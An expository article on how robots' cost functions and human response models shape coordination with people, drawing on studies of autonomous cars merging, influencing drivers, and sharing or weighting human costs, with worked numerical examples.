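# How a robot's cost function affects its coordination with people and its help with their mistakes

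## How a robot's cost function shapes what a person does

A robot that acts on its own has to keep choosing what to do next. Its designers often give it a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to each possible plan. The robot searches for the plan with the lowest number and carries it out. Researchers who train robots by trial and error reverse the sign and call the formula a reward function, so the robot looks for the highest number instead.

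A robot chooses its plan based on its cost function, and that plan can change what nearby people do. A driver brakes because an autonomous car has edged into the lane. Someone taking a mug from a robot arm grips whichever side the arm leaves free. Researchers in human–robot interaction have tried many cost functions. Some count only the robot's own task, while others also count the person's comfort, understanding or effort. The choice affects how well the robot and person coordinate, and sometimes whether the person ends up better or worse off by their own standards.

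### Costs, horizons and replanning

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, build the cost of a plan from two parts. A running cost adds up over the whole movement, as energy use does. A terminal cost applies once, at the end, for example as a penalty for stopping far from the goal:

$$J = h\big(x(t_f)\big) + \int_{t_0}^{t_f} g\big(x(t), u(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here $x$ is the state (for a car, its position, heading and speed), $u$ is the control (steering and acceleration), $g$ is the running cost, $h$ is the terminal cost and $t_f$ is the time when the plan ends. Constraints rule out some plans, such as those that leave the road.

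Their racing example shows that an optimiser minimises only what the formula includes. The only cost is the time needed to finish a lap, so the best plan uses full throttle and steers at the car's physical limits. A passenger would find the ride rough, but the formula has no term for comfort. In traffic, the cost usually has several weighted terms. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a driver's reward as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the road's edge and to other cars.

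The planning horizon is how far ahead the robot adds up costs. A longer horizon takes more computation, but a short one leaves out later costs. For example, a car that plans only one second ahead won't yet slow for a bend three seconds away.

Robots rarely follow a plan to its end. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, in which the robot plans over the whole horizon, executes only the first control, measures the current state, and plans again with the horizon moved one step forward. This suits work near people because the robot can revise its plan as soon as someone does something unexpected. But replanning doesn't correct a prediction that is wrong in the same way every time. If a car's model always predicts that the next driver will brake, the car will repeat that prediction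 at every step as it gets closer.

### Interaction as a two-player game

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that an autonomous car's actions change what other drivers do, whether or not its planner takes this into account. They were objecting to the traditional approach, in which the planner predicts where other drivers will go and keeps out of their way.

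Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the general form. Robot and person are two players who share one state, which covers the world, the robot and the person. Over a horizon of $T$ steps the robot carries out a sequence of actions $u_R$ and the person a sequence $u_H$. Each side has its own cost:

$$C_R(u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_H(u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$$

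Dragan writes these costs as rewards to maximise, which changes only the sign. Each cost depends on both action sequences. The parameters $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ represent the priorities of the robot and the person, such as how much speed matters relative to safety, and neither necessarily knows the other's parameters.

"Game" here includes cases where the two costs are identical, as when a robot and a worker both want a part assembled quickly, and cases where they partly conflict, as when two drivers both want to avoid a crash but each wants to go first. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, add that the setting matters only when the robot's results depend on what the person does and the person is willing to adjust to the robot. A welding arm inside a locked cage, for example, does not meet these conditions.

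Solving such a game in full means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither side could gain by changing only its own. Dragan gives three reasons not to model the person as solving the game this way.

One difficulty is computation, because the robot would have to search over both players' continuous movements together, and each player's best plan depends on the other's. Dragan calls the problem intractable.

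Games between players with different rewards tend to have many equilibria, which would be a problem even for a robot with unlimited computing power. When two cars meet at a bridge wide enough for one, "you go, I wait" is an equilibrium, and so is "I go, you wait". The robot could compute both and still not know which one the other driver has in mind.

Dragan's remaining reason is that people do not make everyday decisions this way. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of that claim for simple games in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 games, each with two players and two options per player. They scored theories on a scale where 0% means predicting no better than random guessing and 100% means predicting as well as a neural network trained on the same choices. Nash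 equilibrium scored 24%, compared with 82% for a model of players who reason one step deep about their opponent, choose with some noise and dislike risk.

Each of those games had only four possible outcomes, so the difficulty of computing an equilibrium cannot explain why people strayed from it. But the players got no feedback between games, while a commuter may have merged at the same junction hundreds of times, so the result is better evidence about someone's first encounter with an unfamiliar robot than about settled habits.

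Some roboticists still use equilibria. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020) uses them to plan a robot's actions beside a person, and describes earlier work that computed an equilibrium to steer a robot through a crowd of pedestrians. Dragan's objections are reasons to approximate, but they don't establish which approximation is best for a given task.

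### The problem the robot solves instead

A much-used approximation drops the two-way reasoning. The robot assumes that the person will take its plan as fixed and choose whatever is best for them in light of it. This is the person's best response:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\min_{u_H} C_H(u_R, u_H)$$

The notation "arg min" means "the choice that makes this cost smallest". The robot then looks for the plan that works out best for itself once the person has responded:

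$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} C_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

For each candidate plan, the robot predicts how the person would respond, scores the combination with its own cost function, and keeps the plan with the lowest score. It executes the first action of that plan, observes what the person does, and plans again. Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game. The robot is the leader only in the sense that the calculation fixes its plan first, which doesn't give it any special right of way.

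The person's half of the calculation is now an ordinary planning problem with a single decision-maker, so the whole problem is much easier to solve. The robot still needs an estimate of $C_H$. Researchers often get one through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded behaviour a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible.

The simplification ignores that drivers do not always take the other car's plan as fixed and sometimes edge forward to make it give way. The best-response formula also assumes that the person knows the robot's whole plan in advance, but as Dragan acknowledges, people have to guess it from how the robot moves.

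A human response model predicts what the person will do for each action the robot could take, and best response is only one such model. Sagheb and colleagues show that many influence methods share the same outer problem and differ in this inner model. Some planners use a prediction that stays the same whatever the robot does. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* describes one such robot, which picks up objects near a person by avoiding the paths it expects the person to take. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) uses a pessimistic model, in which the person sees the robot's action and then does whatever raises the robot's cost the most. Nobody expects people to behave like that, but the assumption protects the robot against the worst they could do.

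### Choices with noise in them

A perfect best response is too exact for real people, who sometimes take the second-best option and occasionally a bad one. The standard repair is to treat the person as noisily rational. Every option has some chance, and the chance falls exponentially as the option's cost rises:

$$P(u_H \mid u_R) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, C_H(u_R, u_H)\big)$$

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call $\beta$ the rationality constant. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach perfect rationality. Suppose that braking has a cost of 2 for a driver and holding speed has a cost of 3. The model gives a 73% chance of braking when $\beta = 1$ and a 95% chance when $\beta = 3$. The robot can use these probabilities to minimise its average cost over the driver's possible responses, instead of planning for only one.

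The model that scored 82% in the matrix games uses a formula of this form for its noise. Zhu and colleagues also found that people choose less reliably, and so with more noise, in more complex games. When they let the noise, the depth of reasoning and the players' beliefs about each other's noise vary from game to game, the score rose to 97%. A designer who tunes the formula's constant on an empty motorway may therefore overestimate how reliably the same drivers choose at a crowded junction.

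### Influence and help

Influence is a change in a person's actions, beliefs or strategy that the robot causes, whether or not the robot planned it. Sagheb and colleagues define it more narrowly, calling a robot's policy influential only if the person behaves differently because of it and the robot's expected reward goes up. That definition suits a designer who wants to optimise influence, but it leaves out side effects that don't benefit the robot. For example, the same researchers point out that drivers may start to drive aggressively around a car that always yields.

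An action that influences people may also stop working once they have seen it often enough. In these researchers' simulator study, drivers gave way less to the same car by the end of 36 encounters.

A robot can influence what a person does without helping them. To measure help, Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, compare what happens with the robot present against what the person would have done alone. They total the person's costs and the robot's costs separately, and count the value of the goals the person reaches. A robot helps if it lowers the cost of reaching a goal or makes possible a goal the person would otherwise have missed. A robot that puts away a pan someone was about to use does not help by this measure, because the person has to fetch it back.

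### How people fall short of their own goals

A robot can help people who would otherwise behave suboptimally, which means choosing an option that serves their own goals less well than another one open to them. A driver who refuses to let a robot car in is inconvenient to the robot, but may be acting optimally.

People with limited foresight choose what is best now and ignore the later consequences. In Dragan's example, someone picks up a mug with the most comfortable grip and then has to change grip to put it on a shelf. Formally, this person minimises the cost of the current step, whereas a far-sighted person would minimise the total cost of all the steps. Chan and colleagues model the same failing either by giving future rewards less weight or by limiting the person's planning to a set number of steps. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a related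 weakness, in which people make plans that they later abandon, and some of them fail to foresee that they will.

A person with biased judgement does look ahead but misjudges what could happen. Chan and colleagues describe several such biases. A loss-averse person gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. An optimist overestimates the probability of pleasant outcomes. Someone under an illusion of control treats a chance event as more predictable than it is, and in the extreme case as certain. Stanford AI Lab's *modeling risky humans* argues that robots need a model of this kind whenever risk is involved. It proposes replacing the noisily rational model with cumulative prospect theory, an account from behavioural economics of how people distort gains, losses and odds.

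People can also make mistakes when they reason well from incomplete or false information. For example, a driver behind a lorry might pull out because they cannot see the pedestrian in front of it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* represents such a person's beliefs as probabilities over the possible states of the world, which the person updates as evidence comes in. A robot's own movement can be part of that evidence. If a robot car brakes sharply, the driver behind it has a reason to suspect that something is in the road.

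Mistakes with different causes can look the same from outside. Someone who drives fast past a stopped bus may not be thinking a few seconds ahead, may underrate the chance that a child will step out, or may not have seen the bus's passengers. A warning would help a driver who had not seen the passengers, but it might do little for one who had seen them and judged the risk small.

A noisily rational model treats all three drivers' mistakes as random slips, which can mislead a robot about what the drivers want. Chan and colleagues simulated people with known biases and had a program infer from their behaviour what they wanted. When the program assumed the people were noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting assumptions. A model with the right type of bias but only a rough estimate of its strength did better than the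 noisily rational one. The researchers knew the simulated people's biases, but a robot working with a real person would first have to find out which kind of mistake the person was making.

### One merge, two design choices

The following example and its numbers are invented. A robot car is planning to enter a lane where a human driver is approaching. It can cut in close in front of the driver, merge in front with a wide gap, or wait and merge behind.

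| Robot's plan | Robot's cost if the driver brakes when needed | Driver's cost if the driver brakes when needed | Robot's cost if the driver never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 1 | 6 | 100 |
| Merge with a wide gap | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Wait behind | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose a robot counts only its own cost and predicts that the driver will brake when needed. It compares its own costs of 1, 2 and 5, and cuts in. The driver's cost of 6 doesn't affect the decision. With the same prediction, a cost function that gave some weight to the driver's costs could lead to a different choice.

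If the cost function stays the same but the response model now predicts that the driver will never brake, the robot compares 100, 8 and 5, and waits, even though it is as selfish as before. A robot that planned for the worse of the two responses would make the same comparison and also wait.

Between these extremes, the selfish robot's choice depends on $p$, its estimate of the probability that the driver fails to brake. On average, cutting in costs $1 + 99p$ and merging with a wide gap costs $2 + 6p$, while waiting always costs 5. Cutting in has the lowest average cost only when $p$ is below about 1.1%. From there up to 50%, the robot merges with a wide gap. This looks courteous, even though its cost function ignores the driver's comfort, so someone who saw only this merge could not tell which kind of cost function the robot had.

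The cost function and the response model are therefore separate design choices, and changing either can change what the robot does. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) gives a household example. A robot carrying plates should bring two if it models its user as a rational agent it cannot mislead, but only one if it models the user as trusting.

A robot's measured helpfulness can also depend heavily on how its testers assume people will respond to it. Patel and Chernova found that household robots scored well with a simulated person whose behaviour never changed, and much worse with one who adapted to what the robot did. With the adaptive person, some earlier methods made more work than they saved. A language model played that person, so the experiment is weak evidence about how real householders would react.

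## Robots that share the person's cost and robots that count only their own

A robot's planning problem becomes much simpler if it assumes that the person wants exactly what it has been built to achieve. Robot and person then have one cost function between them, and the robot looks for the pair of action sequences that makes it smallest:

$$(u_R^*, u_H^*) = \arg\min_{u_R,\,u_H} C(u_R, u_H)$$

The search treats the person's movements as if the robot could control them too. Dragan describes the person as additional degrees of freedom, like extra joints on the robot. Suppose a robot and a person are laying a table. The plan for both of them might have the robot get the plates and the person, who is standing next to the drawer, get the cutlery. The robot then fetches the plates on the assumption that the person will do the rest.

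People usually depart from such a plan at the first step. Dragan says this may be because they don't have quite the same goal, don't know what the robot is optimising, or don't find the best plan. The robot then replans. If the person goes for the plates after all, the robot works out the best joint plan from the new situation and probably turns to the cutlery.

### Dividing up tasks with an online partner

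Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how much replanning helps. They recruited 234 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and analysed the results of 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and six affected by an experimental error.

Each participant clicked on targets to steer a cartoon figure around a screen that it shared with a robot figure. Each layout had five or six targets. Either figure could clear some of them alone, but others needed both figures at once, so whichever arrived first had to wait. The aim was to clear all the targets as fast as possible. Participants earned small bonuses for fast rounds, so their real cost was close to the shared cost in the robot's model.

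Each participant played with three robots. The fixed robot worked out the best division of targets at the start and kept to it unless it became impossible, for example because the person had already cleared a target on the robot's list. The reactive robot worked out a new division each time the person reached a target. The predictive robot did so earlier, while the person's figure was still moving toward the target.

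For half of the participants, the experiment's software passed each click straight to the predictive robot. For the other half, the robot had to infer the target from the figure's movement, and updated its estimate after every step with Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid h_{0:k+1}) \propto P(h_{k+1} \mid g, h_k)\, P(g \mid h_{0:k})$$

Here $g$ is a possible target and $h$ is the figure's position. The first factor on the right comes from the noisily rational model, in which people mostly, but not always, step towards their target. Suppose two targets start out equally likely, and the figure's next step is three times as probable if it is heading for the left target as it is if it is heading for the right one. The estimate for the left target rises from 50% to 75%, and a second such step raises it to 90%. The robot sets the most probable target as the person's next stop and solves the rest of the joint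 plan again.

The experimenters animated the person's figure along a curve that began off to one side, so that the robot would sometimes guess the wrong target. On average, its guess was wrong 27% of the time.

| Comparison | Average time saved per round | Rise in rating on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot instead of fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive robot that infers the target, instead of reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
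| Predictive robot that receives the target, instead of reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

The ratings combine answers to questions about the robot's ability, contribution, trustworthiness, fluency and grasp of the person's goals. Liu and colleagues also asked people every nine rounds which robot they would rather work with, and their preference for the predictive robot grew as they gained experience.

Much of the gain probably came from the robot keeping out of the person's way. The person and robot competed for the same single-figure target 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6% with the reactive robot, 8.6% with the predictive robot that had to infer the person's target, and 1.5% when the robot was told the target. The amount of work the robot did was a less reliable sign of how much it helped. The robot that inferred the target, sometimes wrongly, cleared slightly more targets than the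 one that was told, but its team took longer to finish.

All three robots planned on the false assumption that the person would behave optimally for the rest of the round. Liu and colleagues suggest that this did little harm because the adaptive robots corrected their plans soon after the person departed from optimal behavior. Their experiment can't show how large the benefit would be in ordinary work, because they picked layouts on which simulations predicted that the reactive and predictive robots would perform very differently. The clock also stopped while participants chose their next target, so the times leave out any hesitation that a robot caused. Adapting may be the wrong aim when a factory has set its schedule in advance. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that workers in that situation prefer a robot that takes the lead and gives instructions.

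### One cost, several plans

Two parties can share a cost, know that they share it, and still end up with a poor result. Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, give an example with two robots on a line. The robots start at the same point and should move apart, but moving takes effort. One robot chooses a displacement $x$, the other chooses $y$, and both minimise

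$$l(x,y) = 0.5\,(x^2 + y^2) + \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{x-y}{1.5}\right)^2\right)$$

The first term is the effort and the second is a penalty for being close together. If both robots stay put, the effort is 0 and the penalty is 1, so the total is 1.0. In the best joint plan, the robots move about 0.57 each in opposite directions. The effort is then 0.32 and the penalty 0.56, and the total is 0.886 when computed from unrounded values.

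If one robot moves 0.57 and the other doesn't, the effort is 0.16 and the penalty only falls to 0.87. The total is about 1.03, which is worse than if neither moves. Moving any other distance alone doesn't help either, because the effort always grows faster than the penalty shrinks, so staying put is a Nash equilibrium. If the second robot moves the opposite way, the effort doubles, but so does the gap, and the penalty depends on the square of the gap.

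The point where both robots stay put is a saddle point of the cost function. The cost rises if either robot moves alone, so each one, checking only its own options, finds what looks like a minimum. The cost falls only if both move apart at the same time.

Even if both robots know that a better joint plan exists, they can still fail to coordinate, because there are two such plans. The first robot can go left and the second right, or the other way round. If each follows a different plan, they move side by side in the same direction. Their total is then 1.32, which is 0.32 for effort plus the full penalty of 1.

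Probine and colleagues deal with this by letting the robots communicate at a penalty, and by calculating when during a task communication is worth the penalty. A robot working with a person often has no such channel. In a task with many small steps, replanning can partly solve the problem. Once the person has moved a little to the left, the best joint plan from there is for the robot to go right. But this depends on one of them moving first. If a robot only adapts and the person is waiting to see what it does, the robot can stay at 1.0 indefinitely.

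### Learning what a driver cares about

Drivers on the same road don't share a single cost, so the 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues gives the car and the human driver separate cost functions. The car minimizes only its own, and it predicts the driver's best response from an estimate of the driver's cost that the team obtained through inverse reinforcement learning.

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2016 work, describes the procedure. The driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi$ of five features:

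- distance from the edges of the road
- distance from the middle of the lane
- the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, squared
- how well the car's heading follows the road
- closeness to the other car, measured so that being in line with it counts for more than being beside it

The researchers chose the features by hand, and the program learned only the weights. One person drove in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed preset routes. The program then looked for the weights that made this driving as probable as possible under the noisily rational model:

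$$\max_w \; \frac{\exp\big(R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)\big)}{\int \exp\big(R_H(x^0, u_R, \tilde u_H)\big)\, d\tilde u_H}$$

$R_H$ is the driver's total reward over the drive, and $x^0$ is the starting state. The numerator is the score of what the driver did, and the denominator is the sum of the scores of everything the driver could have done. Good weights make the real drive score well compared with the alternatives. Suppose the driver slowed down to stay in the middle of the lane. A large weight on speed would make faster drives score higher than the real one, so the program would shift weight from speed to lane position.

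The integral is hard to calculate because it covers every possible drive. The team used a method that requires the recorded driving to be better only than similar alternatives, rather than all possible ones. They then assumed that the resulting weights described every driver the car met. This assumption is crude, and Sadigh notes that some drivers are more defensive than the learned model while others would not brake for a merging car at all.

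### Solving one planning problem inside another

Trying plans at random would take far too long, because the car has to solve the driver's planning problem for each one. Sadigh's planner instead starts with one plan and works out which small change would lower the car's cost fastest:

$$\frac{dC_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial C_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial C_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

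The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan. For example, if the car accelerates, it reaches its exit sooner. The second term is the effect through the human driver, who may respond by leaving more or less room. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle sets the second term to zero.

The difficult part is the last factor, which states how the driver's best response shifts when the car's plan does. At a best response, a tiny change in the driver's own actions makes no difference to the driver's cost, so the derivative of that cost is zero. It has to stay at zero after the car changes its plan, and this requirement determines how the response must move:

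$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 C_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 C_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}$$

A driver might want to travel at 30 metres per second but also to match the speed $s$ of the robot car ahead. If the driver's cost for speed $v$ is $(v-30)^2 + (v-s)^2$, the best speed is halfway between 30 and $s$. The second derivative in the first bracket is 4 and the mixed derivative is −2, so the formula gives one half, meaning that the driver's best speed changes by half as much as the robot's speed. When the robot car slows by 2 metres per second, the planner predicts that the driver will slow by 1.

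With this gradient, the car can improve its plan step by step in close to real time. The search is local, so it stops at a plan that no small change would improve, even if a very different plan would be better. For example, a car that starts with a plan to merge behind someone may never reach a plan to merge in front.

Sadigh's model assumes that the driver knows the car's plan. Sadigh considers this reasonable because the planning horizon is short enough for a driver to extrapolate the car's movement, but says that the model would not work well in adversarial situations.

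### Influence as a means and as a goal

In a lane change that Sadigh and colleagues illustrate, the car merges ahead of a driver when its model predicts that the driver will brake, and behind when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle. A car can plan to merge ahead even if its cost function only rewards getting somewhere quickly and has no term for the driver's speed, because the driver's braking opens a gap.

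A designer can also write the desired human reaction into the robot's cost. Sadigh's thesis starts with a car whose cost is much like the one learned from the human driver, rewarding speed and penalising collisions. It then adds a term for something the driver should do, such as a penalty that depends on the square of the driver's speed. With this penalty, the car pulls in front of the driver because the model predicts that the driver will brake. A car penalised only for its own slow progress may make the same move, but this car would make it even if it had no destination to reach.

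The best-known behaviour from this work is a car that backs up slightly at a four-way stop so that a waiting driver will go first. According to Dragan, the car does this when its reward is higher if the person crosses first, because reversing makes crossing safer for the other driver. The designers supplied the preference about who should go first, so the car was not just pursuing its own ends, but the optimiser found the reversing without anyone programming it as a signal.

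A cost function can include a term for the driver's behaviour without accounting for the driver's interests. Crossing first probably suits someone waiting at a junction, but being slowed down on a clear motorway probably doesn't. The penalty on the driver's speed pushes the car to slow them down anyway.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

The user study tested whether real people would react as the car's model predicted. Ten people with at least two years of driving experience used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simulator that showed the road from above. Sadigh compared how they drove near the baseline car and near cars whose cost function included a desired reaction.

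| Term added to the car's cost | What the car did | How people reacted, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the driver's squared speed | Moved in front of the driver | They drove more slowly: $F(1,160) = 228.54$ |
| Reward for the driver being further left, or further right | Occupied two of three lanes | They moved to the intended side: $F(2,227) = 55.58$ |
| Reward for the driver crossing a junction first | Backed up | More of them crossed first: $\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$ |

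In all three situations, a difference this large would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing if the added term had no effect. These statistics don't measure how much speed drivers lost. People's driving shifted in the intended direction but did not match a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

Weights learned from a single person predicted the direction in which ten others would react, which is encouraging for the method. But the tests used repeated measurements of the same ten people, so they are a poor guide to how much drivers vary. Braking for a shape on a screen is also easier than braking hard in traffic with another car close behind.

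Published descriptions of the study's baseline differ. Dragan describes a car that treats the person as an obstacle, while Sadigh's thesis describes a car whose cost lacks the added term. If the thesis is right, the study shows that a designer can pick a reaction and get it from real people, which is different from showing that a selfish car saves time by anticipating them. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) is the better source for the claim about saving time. It reports that the planner was more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles, and it treats the targeted reactions as a separate result.

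### Timid cars and aggressive ones

A car that predicts other drivers' paths and keeps clear of them is safe in a narrow sense, but Dragan points out that it may never manage to merge onto a busy motorway and can get stuck at four-way stops. This happens because its predictions don't account for other drivers making room.

In an invented example, a car joins a motorway at 20 metres per second and gains 1.25 metres per second every second. The driver behind is travelling at 25 metres per second. The car's planner must always keep at least 8 metres between them. The starting gap it needs depends on what it predicts the driver will do.

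| Predicted reaction of the driver | Distance the driver gains before the speeds match | Smallest starting gap the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Holds speed | 10.0 m | 18.0 m |
| Brakes gently, at 1 m/s² | 5.6 m | 13.6 m |
| Brakes hard, at 4 m/s² | 2.4 m | 10.4 m |

If the gaps in heavy traffic are all about 15 metres, a car that predicts other drivers will hold their speed waits indefinitely, while one that predicts they will brake gently can go at once.

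The same table explains why a better prediction can make a selfish car aggressive. Most drivers can and will brake hard to avoid a crash. A planner that has learned this correctly calculates that a gap of 10.4 metres is enough. The other driver's hard braking adds nothing to the car's cost, because its cost function has no term for that driver's discomfort, so the car enters the smaller gap if doing so saves a second.

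*Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* (2017), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, quotes the abstract of a paper on courteous cars. The abstract reports that better optimisation moved cars' behaviour from too conservative to too aggressive, and attributes this to the incentives in the cost function. The timid car had the same incentives, but it gave way because it wrongly predicted a collision, which happened to benefit other drivers. Making the prediction less accurate again would bring back the timidity along with the politeness, so the paper instead adds a courtesy term to the cost function.

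More accurate predictions of other drivers lead a robot car to drive assertively only if they include the car's own influence on those drivers. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) distinguish three levels of model in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*. The simplest predicts that a driver will keep the same speed and heading. A better one predicts that the driver will pursue their own goals without regard to the robot car, so it can foresee, for example, that they will turn into a narrow stretch of road. The third includes the driver's reaction to the car, and only this model gives the car a basis for merging into a tight gap.

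That last kind of model takes the most computing time. Sripathy and colleagues had their car estimate, as it drove, how much reward the better model would add, and switch to it only when the gain exceeded a set penalty for the extra computation. In simulated traffic, this car did about as well as one that always used the best model, with far less computation. The influence-aware prediction was worth the extra computation mainly during critical manoeuvres, so a car could cautiously avoid obstacles for most of a journey and still push in at a junction.

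Relying on a driver to brake is dangerous if the driver doesn't react. In the invented merge, suppose the car enters a gap of 10.4 metres expecting hard braking, but the driver is looking at a phone and holds speed. The gap shrinks to 0.4 metres. The car could replan and try to speed up or swerve, but it would have little time. Sadigh's overview *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates a planner that calls off the merge if it senses that the driver is distracted. A car that can't tell whether the driver is distracted may have to edge over and watch how the driver responds.

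In a virtual-reality experiment by Lee and colleagues, 14 people sat in the driver's seat while an autonomous car signalled a lane change in four different ways. Sideways movement made the car's intention easy to read, but people also found it aggressive. A planner that counts only its own cost would still move sideways, since that gets the car into the lane, and would have no reason to make the movement gentler.

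Lane changes are also only part of driving. According to *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, most experiments have studied encounters where the person has the right of way and the automated car has to act. In its own simulator experiment, the automated car had priority instead, and 19 drivers decided whether to turn left across its path as it approached. The car made small changes of speed to influence their choice. A car with priority can confuse a driver by being too accommodating, because the driver may see it slow down and be unsure whether it is giving way.

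Drivers also try to influence the car, but the leader–follower calculation leaves this out. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from social scientists' argument that autonomous cars have to respond to other drivers' behaviour as human drivers would. A selfish planner that replans responds only when the driver's move changes its own costs. If a driver flashes their lights to ask for room, the car will make room only if refusing would raise its own costs.

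## Adding other people's costs to the robot's own

A selfish car that correctly predicts braking will cut in, because the other driver's discomfort adds nothing to its cost. The simplest remedy is to add that discomfort, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R}\; C_R\big(u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big) + \lambda\, C_H\big(u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the car's objective includes only its own costs, and at $\lambda = 1$ it gives the driver's costs equal weight. The car predicts the driver's response as before, so only the objective changes.

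In the invented merge with three plans, a driver who brakes when needed gives these totals:

| Robot's plan | Robot's cost | Driver's cost | Total | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 1 | 6 | 1 + 6λ | **1.6** | 7 | 13 |
| Merge with a wide gap | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2λ | 2.2 | **4** | 6 |
| Wait behind | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

The car cuts in when $\lambda$ is below 0.25, leaves a wide gap when it is between 0.25 and 1.5, and waits when it is higher, so cars with weights of 0.3 and 1.4 would drive identically here. A higher weight can also increase the combined cost to the car and the driver. At $\lambda = 2$ the car waits, which raises its own cost by 3 compared with leaving a wide gap and lowers the driver's by only 2.

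The weight means little unless both costs are in comparable units. If the designers had used a scale that doubled the driver's costs, the thresholds would fall to 0.125 and 0.75, and a car with $\lambda = 1$ would wait. When costs are learned from driving data, the usual method assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices, so it fits an erratic driver's behavior by shrinking all of that driver's costs. A car that added these costs to its own would therefore give less weight to the interests of erratic drivers.

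### Six selfishness factors on a short road

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested different weights with people. Their car and a human driver start in adjacent lanes and have to swap lanes before the road ends. The car maximises a joint reward:

$$R_J = \alpha R_R + (1-\alpha) R_H$$

Here $\alpha$ is the selfishness factor. The car optimizes only its own reward when $\alpha = 1$ and only the human's when $\alpha = 0$. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the earlier formula with $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

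At each time step, the car's reward is −10 for a collision, zero outside its goal lane and close to 1 inside it, so it gets more reward by merging early. The researchers assumed that the human driver had the same kind of reward. The planner searches over both cars' actions for the next six seconds and replans at every step.

The team recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had driving licences. Each participant drove 18 trials with a keyboard, viewing the road from above. The software picked one of six selfishness factors and a road of 100 or 200 metres for each trial. Nobody told the participants that a computer was driving the other car. The team recorded 325 trials and counted a failure whenever a driver did not reach the goal lane before the road ended.

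| α | Equivalent λ | Human's failures | Car's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.6 cut the car's failure rate from 6.7% to 2.1% and the human's from 8.3% to 4.3%. In the successful trials, people also reached their lane significantly sooner at 0.6 than at 1. The car merged at least as quickly at 0.4 and 0.6 as it did at the selfish setting of 1.

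The failure rates are based on very few failures. The 325 trials were spread over six values, about 54 each, so 2.1% is probably one failed trial and 6.7% about four. The result for merge times is better evidence, although the people in the study had no particular reason to hurry, since they were told only to change lanes safely and naturally before the road ended.

### Why the fully altruistic car failed

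At $\alpha = 0$ the car's goal lane has no effect on its score. Once the human has merged, or is sure to, many plans for the car score equally well and the planner picks among them at random. Bansal and colleagues show a trial in which the car steers towards its goal lane, turns back, and then wanders between the lanes although nobody is in its way. Over all trials at this setting, the car missed its goal lane 52.2% of the time. The human drivers also failed more often than with any other version of the car, perhaps because they could not tell what it was going to do.

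After each trial, participants said whether the other car had been considerate of their goals. From $\alpha = 0.2$ upwards, fewer participants called the car considerate as it became more selfish. But they judged it least considerate at $\alpha = 0$, when it served only their goals. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver seems to be acting rationally.

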